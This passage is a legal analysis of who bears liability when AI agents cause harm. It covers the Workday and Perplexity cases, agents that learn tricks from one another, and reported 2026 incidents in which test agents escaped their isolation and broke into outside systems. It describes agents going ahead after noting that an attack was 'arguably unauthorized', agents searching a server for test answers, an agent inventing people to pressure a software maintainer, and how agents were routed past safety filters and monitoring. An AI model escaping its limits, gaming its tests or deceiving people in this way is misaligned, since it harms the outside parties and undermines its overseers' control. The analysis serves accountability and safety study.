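American discrimination statutes bind employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that Workday's software had a discriminatory effect. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) recounts that she found Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday a function they traditionally perform themselves. Its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting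 others. She treated the company as the agent, so she did not have to treat its software as a legal person. According to Law and the Workplace, a legal blog, she saw no meaningful distinction between software and human decision-makers for this purpose. If the law drew one, employers could delegate discrimination to software and its makers would escape liability.

The judge did not treat companies that only supply a tool as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has made no decision and is not the employer's agent.

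Chang defends the ruling against the objection that an agent normally works under the principal's control, but Workday's customers could not inspect its decision rules. He replies that they kept the *right* of control, since they could cancel the contract, reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual rejections. They had handed over the moment-to-moment screening, an arrangement he calls "Functional Control Inversion". The contra case was about whether a sponsor with an unused power of control was responsible for its fighters' conduct, whereas here the customers' power helps to make Workday answerable for its own screening.

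Chang would draw the boundary according to how much influence the software's output has in practice. If recruiters almost never override its recommendations, the company that supplies the software has in effect made the decision, even though a person clicks the button. He contrasts this with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case about a false answer from ChatGPT. A journalist chose the question, read the answer and recognised within about ninety minutes that it was false, so Chang treats the journalist as the decision-maker.

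On the same reasoning, B would answer for decisions that C has delegated to the purchasing agent, such as which suppliers to approach. Chang thinks a developer that only releases weights is outside the agency relationship, because the company using them has delegated nothing to the developer. A developer that serves its model online, as A does, is harder to place, because A has a contract with B and A's servers compute every choice the agent makes. But A has agreed to supply a model, not to buy motors, so it looks more like the spreadsheet maker than like Workday.

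Mobley has not yet proved discrimination. In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. She mostly rejected another attempt to narrow the case on 22 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the claims and says that its tools do not make hiring decisions. If it can prove that, it would fall on the protected side of Chang's own boundary.

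The ruling also has limited reach because it depends on a statute that extends employers' duties to their agents. The law on database intrusions may contain no such extension. Under the ruling, employers remain responsible for their own hiring, though Workday and its customers can divide the cost of liability in their contracts.

### Perplexity and the shopper's browser

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, and Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon block the assistant's traffic. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

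In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant away from Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' consent did not matter to that court, because Amazon itself had not authorised the access. The appeal judges focused instead on who had accessed the store. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a news report on Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter.

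On 4 August 2026, the appeal court lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the technical facts that decided the case. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

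The court said it was not creating a general regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the court did not rule out that a developer could control its agent so closely that the developer itself has accessed the computer.

The location of the browser is a poor guide to control. Perplexity's servers would have chosen the same steps if they had contacted Amazon directly, and the user would have known just as little about those steps. Tests of control over the agent would therefore give the same result for both designs. But the court was interpreting "accesses" in a criminal statute, where a narrow reading protects people from punishment they could not have expected.

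McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as better than the one it replaced. In comments on the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a 2007 case that is hard to reconcile with the new decision. Ticketmaster won that case against RMG, which supplied software that customers used to buy scarce tickets in bulk. Goldman understands that the customers operated the software but that RMG helped, for instance by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses. He expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users, and warns that at some point, which nobody can yet identify, the provider may become the legally relevant actor.

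If the purchasing agent ran in C's browser, the appeal court's reasoning would suggest that C had accessed the supplier's database. But C asked only for cheap motors, so it is hard to say that C accessed the database *intentionally*, as the statute requires. On this view B did not access the database, and the agent is not a person. The supplier might then have no claim against anyone under the anti-hacking statute, even though an outsider had plainly entered its database. If the agent ran on B's servers, B could count as having accessed the database, but the supplier would still have to prove intent.

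On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then amended its complaint and, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. New evidence about those servers could change the result, which depended heavily on what they did. Amazon is also relying more on contract law. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. A claim for breach of those conditions could be brought against the shopper, who has the least influence over how the assistant browses.

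In both cases, a company's software carried out someone else's task. Judge Lin treated the delegation as a reason to hold the company responsible, while the appeal court treated the software as the user's tool. Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The one in Mobley's case extends duties to those who perform an employer's functions, while the one in Amazon's case punishes the person who enters a computer. For the purchasing agent, the reasoning in Mobley's case points to B, and the reasoning in Amazon's case may point to C. A court hearing the supplier's claim could not decide whose act the intrusion was without also considering the legal purpose of attributing it.

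### Harm from agents with different owners

In the cases so far, every party has contributed to the same agent. *Agents of Chaos* describes a harder case, in which agents trigger one another's behaviour and may belong to different owners.

Suppose company D's purchasing agent discovers the trick with the customer number and posts the low price it got in an online marketplace, with a note explaining how it got it. C's agent reads the note and uses the same trick. Together, the two agents send 10,000 queries to the supplier's database, and the database crashes.

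Nobody had effective control of this combined intrusion. Nobody had overall control either, because the agents belong to different companies and no one organised or planned what they did together. Role-based attribution works better, with B answering for C's agent and D's deployer answering for D's agent, whatever either agent learned from the other. The supplier does not have to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

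It is less clear whether D's deployer should also answer for the queries that C's agent sent. Under Article 16, the deployer would need to have known that its agent was teaching others to break in, which is unlikely. A negligence claim would depend partly on causation, which a simulation could help to prove. A technician could run many copies of C's agent in a simulated marketplace and might find that 40 of every 100 copies that read the note break in, compared with 2 of every 100 that do not read it. If 2 of the 40 would have broken in anyway, the note caused the other 38, or 95 per cent of the break-ins. Civil courts usually require only that a cause be more likely than not. But the simulation would have to resemble the real marketplace, and the calculation is harder to use when an agent has read several such notes, since any one of them might have been enough to cause the break-in.

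An agent that behaved well when B tested it alone may behave differently under the influence of other agents, so a careful deployer in B's position should also test it alongside others, including agents that cheat. Technically blocking the agent's access to private databases would be more reliable than any test, because the block works regardless of where the agent learned to access them.

If both deployers are responsible, dividing the loss resembles the Commission's example of the polluted river. A court could divide it by the number of queries each agent sent. If C's agent sent 6,000 of the 10,000 queries, B's share would be €240,000. But if the database could have handled 7,000 queries, neither agent would have crashed it alone, and each deployer could argue that its own agent's queries were harmless. A court should reject that defence, because otherwise the supplier would recover nothing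 from two companies whose agents both entered its database without permission.

The marketplace operator might have been able to prevent the crash more easily than either deployer. It did not build or instruct the agents, so the intrusion is not attributable to it under any of the tests. But it could see the note explaining the trick and other agents starting to use the trick. Once the supplier or anyone else had told the operator what the note was for, due diligence would require it to take the note down and warn the deployers.

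## When an agent acts against or beyond its instructions

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, was running the test they were taking and had given them their tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Because OpenAI held all three roles, the remaining question is whether it is responsible for something it did not tell the agents to do.

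### The intrusions of 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had left off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, to see the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work without open internet access, but they used previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's own systems to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

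A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), treats the episode as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In its written reasoning, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its search for a solution. Another paused until a fellow agent sent a message telling it to go ahead, which it took as authorization. Others refused to take part.

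The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The test environment belonged to another company, Irregular. Anthropic told the model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, and said that there was no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

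In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company that had no part in the scenario. An internal research model caused the third intrusion and stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In all three cases, Anthropic was the developer and user, and shared the deployer's role with Irregular.

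On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar disclosure. It had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

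### Disobedience and mistake

The table applies the tests to the two companies by analogy, and assumes that national law makes the intrusions wrongful.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | A fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Probably not | Arguable for the company that shared the fictional target's name, otherwise no | Someone at the company watched the intrusion and let it continue |
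| Overall control | Yes, if a court drops the requirement of an organised group | The same, perhaps together with Irregular | The company only supplied the model, and an outsider organised the test |
| Role-based attribution | Yes | Yes | Somebody else gave the agents their job, for instance after stealing the model |
| Due diligence | Probably in breach | Probably in breach, and perhaps Irregular too | The company checked the isolation and monitored the runs, and the agents still got out |

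Outcomes are least certain under the effective control test. In its commentary on Article 8, the International Law Commission says that a state which gives private people lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. But if those people acted under the state's effective control, their conduct is still attributed to the state even if they ignored a particular instruction. In doubtful cases, the Commission asks whether the wrongful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

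OpenAI asked for attacks on test software, which is lawful. The search of Hugging Face's servers looks incidental because it served the assigned task, but the test's isolation set a limit that the agents plainly crossed. OpenAI ran the test, choosing the models, tasks and computers, but it did not run the intrusion. It connected the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July, nine days after the agents had begun executing commands on Hugging Face's servers. If an engineer had read the agents' messages on 10 July and left the test running, effective control would be much easier to establish.

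The prompt given to Anthropic's agents made a false statement about internet access but did not forbid it, and it set no limits on where to look, so the agents did not disobey in the same way. Suppose the owner of a derelict house gives a demolition crew the wrong address, and they knock down a neighbour's home. He never wanted that, but he did order the demolition of the building at that address. His mistake bears more on whether he was at fault than on whose act the demolition was.

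Anthropic's instruction resembles his, at least where the agent attacked the real company that shared the fictional company's name. But Mačák's requirement that an instruction show a will to authorize the unlawful conduct favors Anthropic, because Anthropic wanted an attack on a target that did not exist. Anthropic's case under this test is stronger for the attack on the security company, which nobody had named even by mistake.

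A follow-up, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), advises outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The advice is about safety, but it would also matter in court, because a later intrusion would be disobedience. That helps the company under effective control, unless it was running the intrusion. It would make no difference under role-based attribution, where Article 7 makes an organ's disobedience irrelevant.

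Overall control normally requires an organised group, and it is debatable whether the OpenAI agents were one. They showed some organisation when they set up a message board, divided the work and at one point waited for a single agent's signal. But OpenAI had not enabled communication between them and had no part in this organisation. Discipline was also weak, since agents ignored one another's requests to pause. A court would do better to rely on OpenAI's own role in organising the test.

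Under role-based attribution, OpenAI's best argument would be that some agents had stopped pursuing their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords for the others. They would then have left their role, like a soldier who deserts and joins a gang. The comparison is poor because these agents were still running on the computers OpenAI had assigned to the test, and much of what they did was an attempt to pass it.

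A claimant arguing that OpenAI failed to exercise due diligence would find the best evidence in OpenAI's own account. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to an outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI also did not run its monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, which is strong evidence of causation. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the isolation, and the agents got through it using previously unknown flaws.

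Anthropic cannot say the same, because the connection was open. In its follow-up, Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It reports no earlier warning like OpenAI's, but checking the connection before each test might well have been enough. Irregular could also have made that check.

AISI's case is the only one to which the law of state responsibility applies directly. If AISI is an organ of the British state, as a government institute seems to be, its test of the agent was official work, and Britain could not defend itself by saying that nobody ordered the agent to deceive anyone. On Gaeta's reasoning, the agent's approach to the maintainer would be Britain's act. Writers who look only at human decisions would examine AISI's choice to allow internet access without purpose-built monitoring, a trade-off that AISI admits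 it did not revisit quickly enough as models improved. Either way, an injured state would have to identify an obligation that Britain had breached, and a failed attempt to trick one maintainer may not breach any.

### The incentive to avoid control

Under the effective control test, OpenAI's position is better because nobody was watching. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who worried that operators could escape liability by failing to control their systems. Oliver was writing in 2021 about agency law, in which a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much the principal controls the agent.

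An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. A firm's agent has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing an intrusion that costs outsiders €2 million, an expected loss of €80,000. Monitoring costs €50,000 a year and reduces the chance to 1 per cent, which lowers the expected loss to €20,000. It is worth buying because it prevents €60,000 of expected loss. But suppose a court would attribute the remaining intrusions to the firm only if it monitors, because without monitoring it lacks the necessary control. Monitoring would then raise the firm's own expected costs from zero to €70,000 a year.

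Role-based attribution removes this incentive. The firm monitors because it expects to pay €80,000 without monitoring and €70,000 with it. A duty of care that requires monitoring also removes the incentive. A firm that complies pays only the €50,000 cost of monitoring, while one that doesn't is liable for the intrusions that monitoring would have prevented, an expected €60,000. The remaining €20,000 in expected losses, which monitoring wouldn't prevent, falls on the firm under role-based attribution and on the victims under a duty of care.

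Kolt proposes asking which parties could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to remedy it. A court would look at what each party knew, for instance from safety tests, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and what money and expertise it had. A company would no longer benefit from ignoring what its agent does, because the court would consider what the company could have done. Considering resources is harder to justify, since a rich developer might have to pay for a deployer's mistake mainly because it can afford to.

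Another solution is to ask what control a party *should* have kept. Kolt suggests a rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, similar to American rules on negligent selection and supervision. Such a rule needs a baseline, and AI companies have begun to write one. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its less restricted models to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, state the limits in the prompt, and use a monitor that stops any run that exceeds them. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

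The advice about solvable tasks addresses one of the causes of the intrusion. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A company that sets an agent an impossible task and lets it keep trying makes the agent more likely to use an unauthorised method. The same could be true of the bookkeeping agent, which had a Friday deadline and a locked portal.

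A court could also go further and treat a party as if it had the control it should have kept, which would make the intrusion itself that party's act. This is close to Chircop's proposal for states and has the same weakness, because it treats a careless tester like someone who ordered the attack. A duty of care corrects the incentive without equating the two, but it can create other incentives. Kolt notes that if agents built for a particular field must meet a higher standard, large developers may avoid building them and leave the work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

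The main American anti-hacking statute requires knowledge or intent, but under the criminal law doctrine of *wilful blindness*, a person who deliberately avoids confirming a suspected fact may count as knowing it. The law firm Alston & Bird's advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says this could matter when a company gives a capable agent a vague goal and deliberately doesn't ask how the agent achieves it. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the intrusion, the firm expects intent to be hard to prove, unless the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions.

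OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safety controls, but they did so to find out what the models could do, which is nearly the opposite of wilful blindness. The warnings OpenAI received in May count more against it, although a message that never reached the right people suggests poor organisation more than a decision not to know.

### The exact path or the kind of harm

A duty of care covers only foreseeable harm, and whether an agent's conduct was foreseeable often depends on how precisely a court describes it. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted which flaws the agents would combine, or that they would choose Hugging Face. But the general risk that they would attack somebody outside was arguably foreseeable, because it is one reason to isolate an agent that is practising cyberattacks, and OpenAI had kept these agents off the open internet.

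*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) sets out the dispute over foreseeability in American negligence law. Yavar Bathaee argues that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, the law can hardly expect a reasonable person to. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that an AI system's unforeseeable act often breaks the causal link between a human error and the harm. By contrast, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm surprised them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects the assumption that AI is too unusual for existing liability law and, by Abungu's account, thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable.

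Existing law does not fully support either side, because American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a claim and apply a different test at each. When they decide whether the defendant was careless (*breach*), it is enough that the kind of danger was foreseeable. Abungu borrows the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

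Courts look more closely at what happened when they decide whether the harm was too remote (*proximate cause*). The injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, and a claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected. The security company in Anthropic's case might have trouble on this point. Anthropic could argue that nobody testing a model against an imaginary company would foresee its effect on a stranger's malware scanner. The security company could reply that anyone who publishes harmful software on a public registry endangers everyone who downloads from it, and that its scanner was obviously one of those downloaders.

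Courts differ most at the *duty* stage, where a judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim any care. In *Palsgraf* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's parcel of fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because the danger to her was not foreseeable. Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from this stage. Courts in New York and some other states still examine the particular facts, and can end a case before a jury hears it.

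Abungu gives the example of a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who asks whether this exact sequence of events was foreseeable may dismiss the claim. Abungu argues that judges should instead accept, at the duty stage, that any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction is foreseeable. The developer could still win, because the jury would consider the details when deciding breach and proximate cause.

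Abungu's reason is that developers chose the unpredictability. They could build simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow, but they prefer complex models trained to pursue goals because these perform better. He argues that a company should not escape liability by citing unpredictability it accepted in exchange for performance. To the objection that nearly the whole industry builds AI this way, he answers that courts have often found an industry's customs careless. He also doubts that companies' research into how their models work is much of an excuse, since he thinks they treat it as secondary to performance.

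The argument is persuasive when the developer could have built a more predictable agent for the same job, but often it couldn't have. A simple set of rules cannot read a mailbox and deal with hundreds of suppliers' websites, so the realistic alternative to an opaque agent may be no agent at all. The developer would then be liable for choosing to release the agent, which starts to look like strict liability. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a related objection to removing foreseeability from duty, arguing that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that his reform leaves foreseeability to the later stages and that compensating victims matters too. His answer works for the duty stage, but claimants can still lose at a later stage if the exact path to the harm was unforeseeable.

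His proposal also covers only personal injury, which the law has long taken more seriously than financial loss. It would not help Hugging Face or the supplier whose records the bookkeeping agent corrupted, although the argument about developers' choices applies equally to them. Kolt questions more broadly whether a foreseeability limit suits agents at all while their behaviour remains unpredictable.

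### California's rule and a federal draft

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from asserting that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). They can still offer evidence about causation or foreseeability.

The rule removes a defence but does not create a new ground of liability. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty and was careless. OpenAI could not argue that it is not responsible because the agents acted on their own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to find a way out. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, so judges will have to decide when evidence of unpredictability amounts to the forbidden defence. If a court requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, it would allow little of this evidence. If it requires the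 exact way the harm occurred to be foreseeable, it would allow most of what the legislature meant to exclude.

AB 316 also does little to reduce firms' incentive to avoid controlling their agents. A firm that never monitored its agent cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but the claimant will still lose if the underlying rule requires proof of control.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had not ordered the action, and it would gain nothing by monitoring its models less. In the Hugging Face case, the developer also organised the test, so this rule and role-based attribution would both hold the same company responsible.

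The results differ when the developer and the deployer are separate. Role-based attribution makes the bookkeeping firm responsible for the break-in at the supplier's portal, whereas a rule aimed at developers would make the company that trained the model pay, though it had never heard of the supplier. AISI's test is an even harder case. Under the developer rule, if the malicious code had got into the software project and damaged its users' computers, Anthropic would have had to pay for the damage, even though AISI had opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and written the prompt. Anthropic could try to recover the money from AISI, and would presumably want a contract allowing this before lending out its next model.

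## Proving who controlled an agent and who knew of the risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed what their agents had done in 2026, which settled whose agents they were. Most victims will start with much less evidence. The supplier whose records the bookkeeping agent corrupted has a damaged database and a record of a login at an odd hour, with the network address it came from. The prompts, permissions and test results that would decide its claim are on other companies' computers.

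### What a claimant has to prove

Each test depends on different facts, and an outsider can establish some of them much more easily than others. The table starts with the test that an outsider can most easily show is met without court-ordered documents.

| Test | Fact to prove | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based attribution | Who gave the agent its job | Product pages, contracts, emails the agent sent |
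| Due diligence | What a party knew, and which precautions it failed to take | Warnings in the sender's files, tests and safeguards in the defendant's |
| Overall control | Support, plus a part in organising the agent's work | Months of settings, instructions and invoices |
| Effective control | An order or approval for this operation, or proof of who ran it | Prompts and approval records from a particular hour |

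Role-based attribution is the easiest to prove because companies advertise what their agents do. The bookkeeping firm's website and its contract with the client would probably be enough. For due diligence, a supplier that emailed a warning can use that email to prove what the firm knew and when, but it cannot see what the firm had tested. Overall control requires proof of a pattern over time, though a claimant can assemble it from many small pieces of evidence. Proof of effective control may depend on a single typed sentence.

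If a judge orders disclosure, much of this ranking could reverse. Prompts are written and approvals are timestamped, so they can leave a record that a spoken order to a militia may not. With complete logs, effective control might become the easiest test to apply, because the judge could read what the client asked for and see whether anyone approved the login. Due diligence would still be difficult, since the judge could not tell from logs alone whether another month of testing would have been reasonable.

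To apply any of the four tests, the claimant must also know whose agent it was. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. More than 1.5 million agent accounts appeared within days, but only about 17,000 people operated them, an average of nearly ninety each. Often nothing visible distinguishes an agent from a human user, let alone identifies the person behind it.

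### Technical, political and legal attribution

Chen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "attribution" in cyber cases. *Technical attribution* uses forensic evidence to establish where an operation came from and how it worked. *Political attribution* is a public declaration that a particular state is to blame, often based on intelligence. *Legal attribution* applies rules such as Article 8 to decide whether the conduct counts as the state's own.

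A state may take *countermeasures*, meaning otherwise unlawful steps to make another state stop its wrong, only if an earlier wrongful act is legally attributable to that other state. If investigators trace an intrusion to a server in a foreign capital, a minister in the targeted state may accuse the foreign government years before a tribunal considers whether the people using the server were acting on that government's instructions. The minister may be right, but the accusation alone does not entitle her government to take countermeasures.

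The Articles on State Responsibility do not cover evidence, so courts have developed their own rules. The party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. Some writers would reverse this *burden of proof* for cyberattacks and make the state whose infrastructure the attack came from prove that it was not responsible, because it has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find no such reversal in existing law. They also cite UN governmental experts, who said in a 2015 report that an attack's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The same caution makes sense for companies, since thousands of unrelated customers may run agents from one cloud provider's addresses.

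The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. Chen and colleagues describe four levels that scholars have identified:

- **Prima facie evidence** is enough unless the other side rebuts it.
- **A preponderance of the evidence** outweighs the evidence on the other side.
- **Clear and convincing evidence** makes the claim highly probable.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt** leaves no room for rational doubt.

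No single standard of proof applies in every international court. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges, which is close to the criminal standard. It required such evidence for the claim that Serbia had committed genocide. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

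Governments usually respond to cyberattacks without going to court, and the paper's Chinese and European authors disagree about what evidence a government needs to do so. The European authors think that international law sets no specific standard of evidence outside legal proceedings, but that a government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself be acting unlawfully. The Chinese authors would require the evidence to meet some minimum threshold. The prevailing view is that a more severe response needs stronger evidence. No state that has published its legal position has said that the law requires it to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation.

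A claimant may not get the other side's documents even in court. In the Bosnian case, parts of the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council were blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to demand unredacted copies, but the Court declined.

The best evidence of who controls an agent may be on a server abroad, and a government might break into that server to get it. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court condemned Britain's unlawful search for mines but relied on what Britain had found. The Chinese authors would in principle reject illegally obtained evidence as a basis for public attribution. The European authors would let a state rely on it but hold the state responsible for how it got the evidence.

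### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers had built a framework to divide each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

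Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved main steps such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and using stolen passwords, and decided what data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per hacking campaign. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

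The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures effort, which is a poor guide to control. A general who gives six orders during a battle can control the troops while doing almost none of the fighting. The operators chose the victims and approved the break-ins, so they had effective control of the agents on any reasonable reading of the test. They were also users and, because they built the framework around Claude Code, largely deployers.

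It is much harder to establish whether the operators' conduct is attributable to China. Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* report, notes that Anthropic did not explain in its account how it had identified them. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the account and objected to "accusations made without evidence". Logan Graham of Anthropic cited technical evidence for the assessment when he testified to Congress in December 2025, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic's public naming of China resembles political attribution, although it came from a company.

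Even if Anthropic is right that the campaign was state-sponsored, that term covers several legal situations. If the operators were intelligence officers, they were organs of the state, and nobody would have to prove control. If they were contractors whom a ministry had told to break into these organisations, they acted on instructions. Or they may have chosen the targets themselves and looked for a buyer afterwards. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* explains that China's state-affiliated hacking groups function essentially as businesses, selling stolen information to government and commercial customers, and that this campaign fits the pattern. Buying the data later would not prove that the government had ordered or run the intrusions, and passively benefiting from them would not amount to adopting them under Article 11.

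The extra steps can make a court much less certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court is 95 per cent sure that Anthropic identified the right group. Assuming that is right, it puts the chance that the state sponsored the group at 80 per cent, and assuming both are right, it puts the chance that the state ordered or ran these intrusions at 50 per cent. The chance that Anthropic's assessment is correct is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent, and the chance that the state also had effective control is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 per cent. The court could therefore accept Anthropic's assessment and still reject the claim. Proving overall control would require less specific evidence, but proof of sponsorship alone would not be enough.

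Anthropic, a victim and a court would each have different evidence.

| Question | What Anthropic could see | What a victim could see | What a court would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did China control the operators? | Accounts, prompts and technical traces, but only from the use of Claude | Traces on its own systems | Proof of official posts, orders or coordination |
| Did the operators control the agents? | Their prompts and approvals | At most, activity too fast for people | Anthropic's logs, or the operators' own |
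| Did Anthropic take reasonable care? | Its tests, alerts and response | Anthropic's public statements | Internal records, including those from before the first alert |

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Such reports usually include these technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Graham testified that Anthropic had notified the affected entities and shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI laboratories. That would not help a victim that Anthropic had failed to identify.

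Claude also kept detailed notes on the systems it found, the passwords it collected and the methods it used. Human intruders rarely leave such useful evidence. But the notes are unreliable, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. A court should give more weight to the raw record of commands and responses than to an agent's summary of its own work.

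Anthropic neither ordered nor organised the intrusions, so a claim against it would have to be for a lack of due care. It had identified an earlier case of hackers using Claude in June 2025, so it could hardly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. It then spent ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them. A company breached in the first week would want to know whether an earlier alert had gone unread, and one breached during those ten days would ask why Anthropic had not cut the hackers off sooner. Anthropic could answer that the hackers had disguised their work and that it needed time to find all their accounts, but checking this would require its internal records.

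There would have been even less evidence if the hackers had used a model with published weights, because they might have held the only logs. Just Security notes that the campaign was discovered only because the model was proprietary and Anthropic could see how the hackers used it.

### Logs and registers

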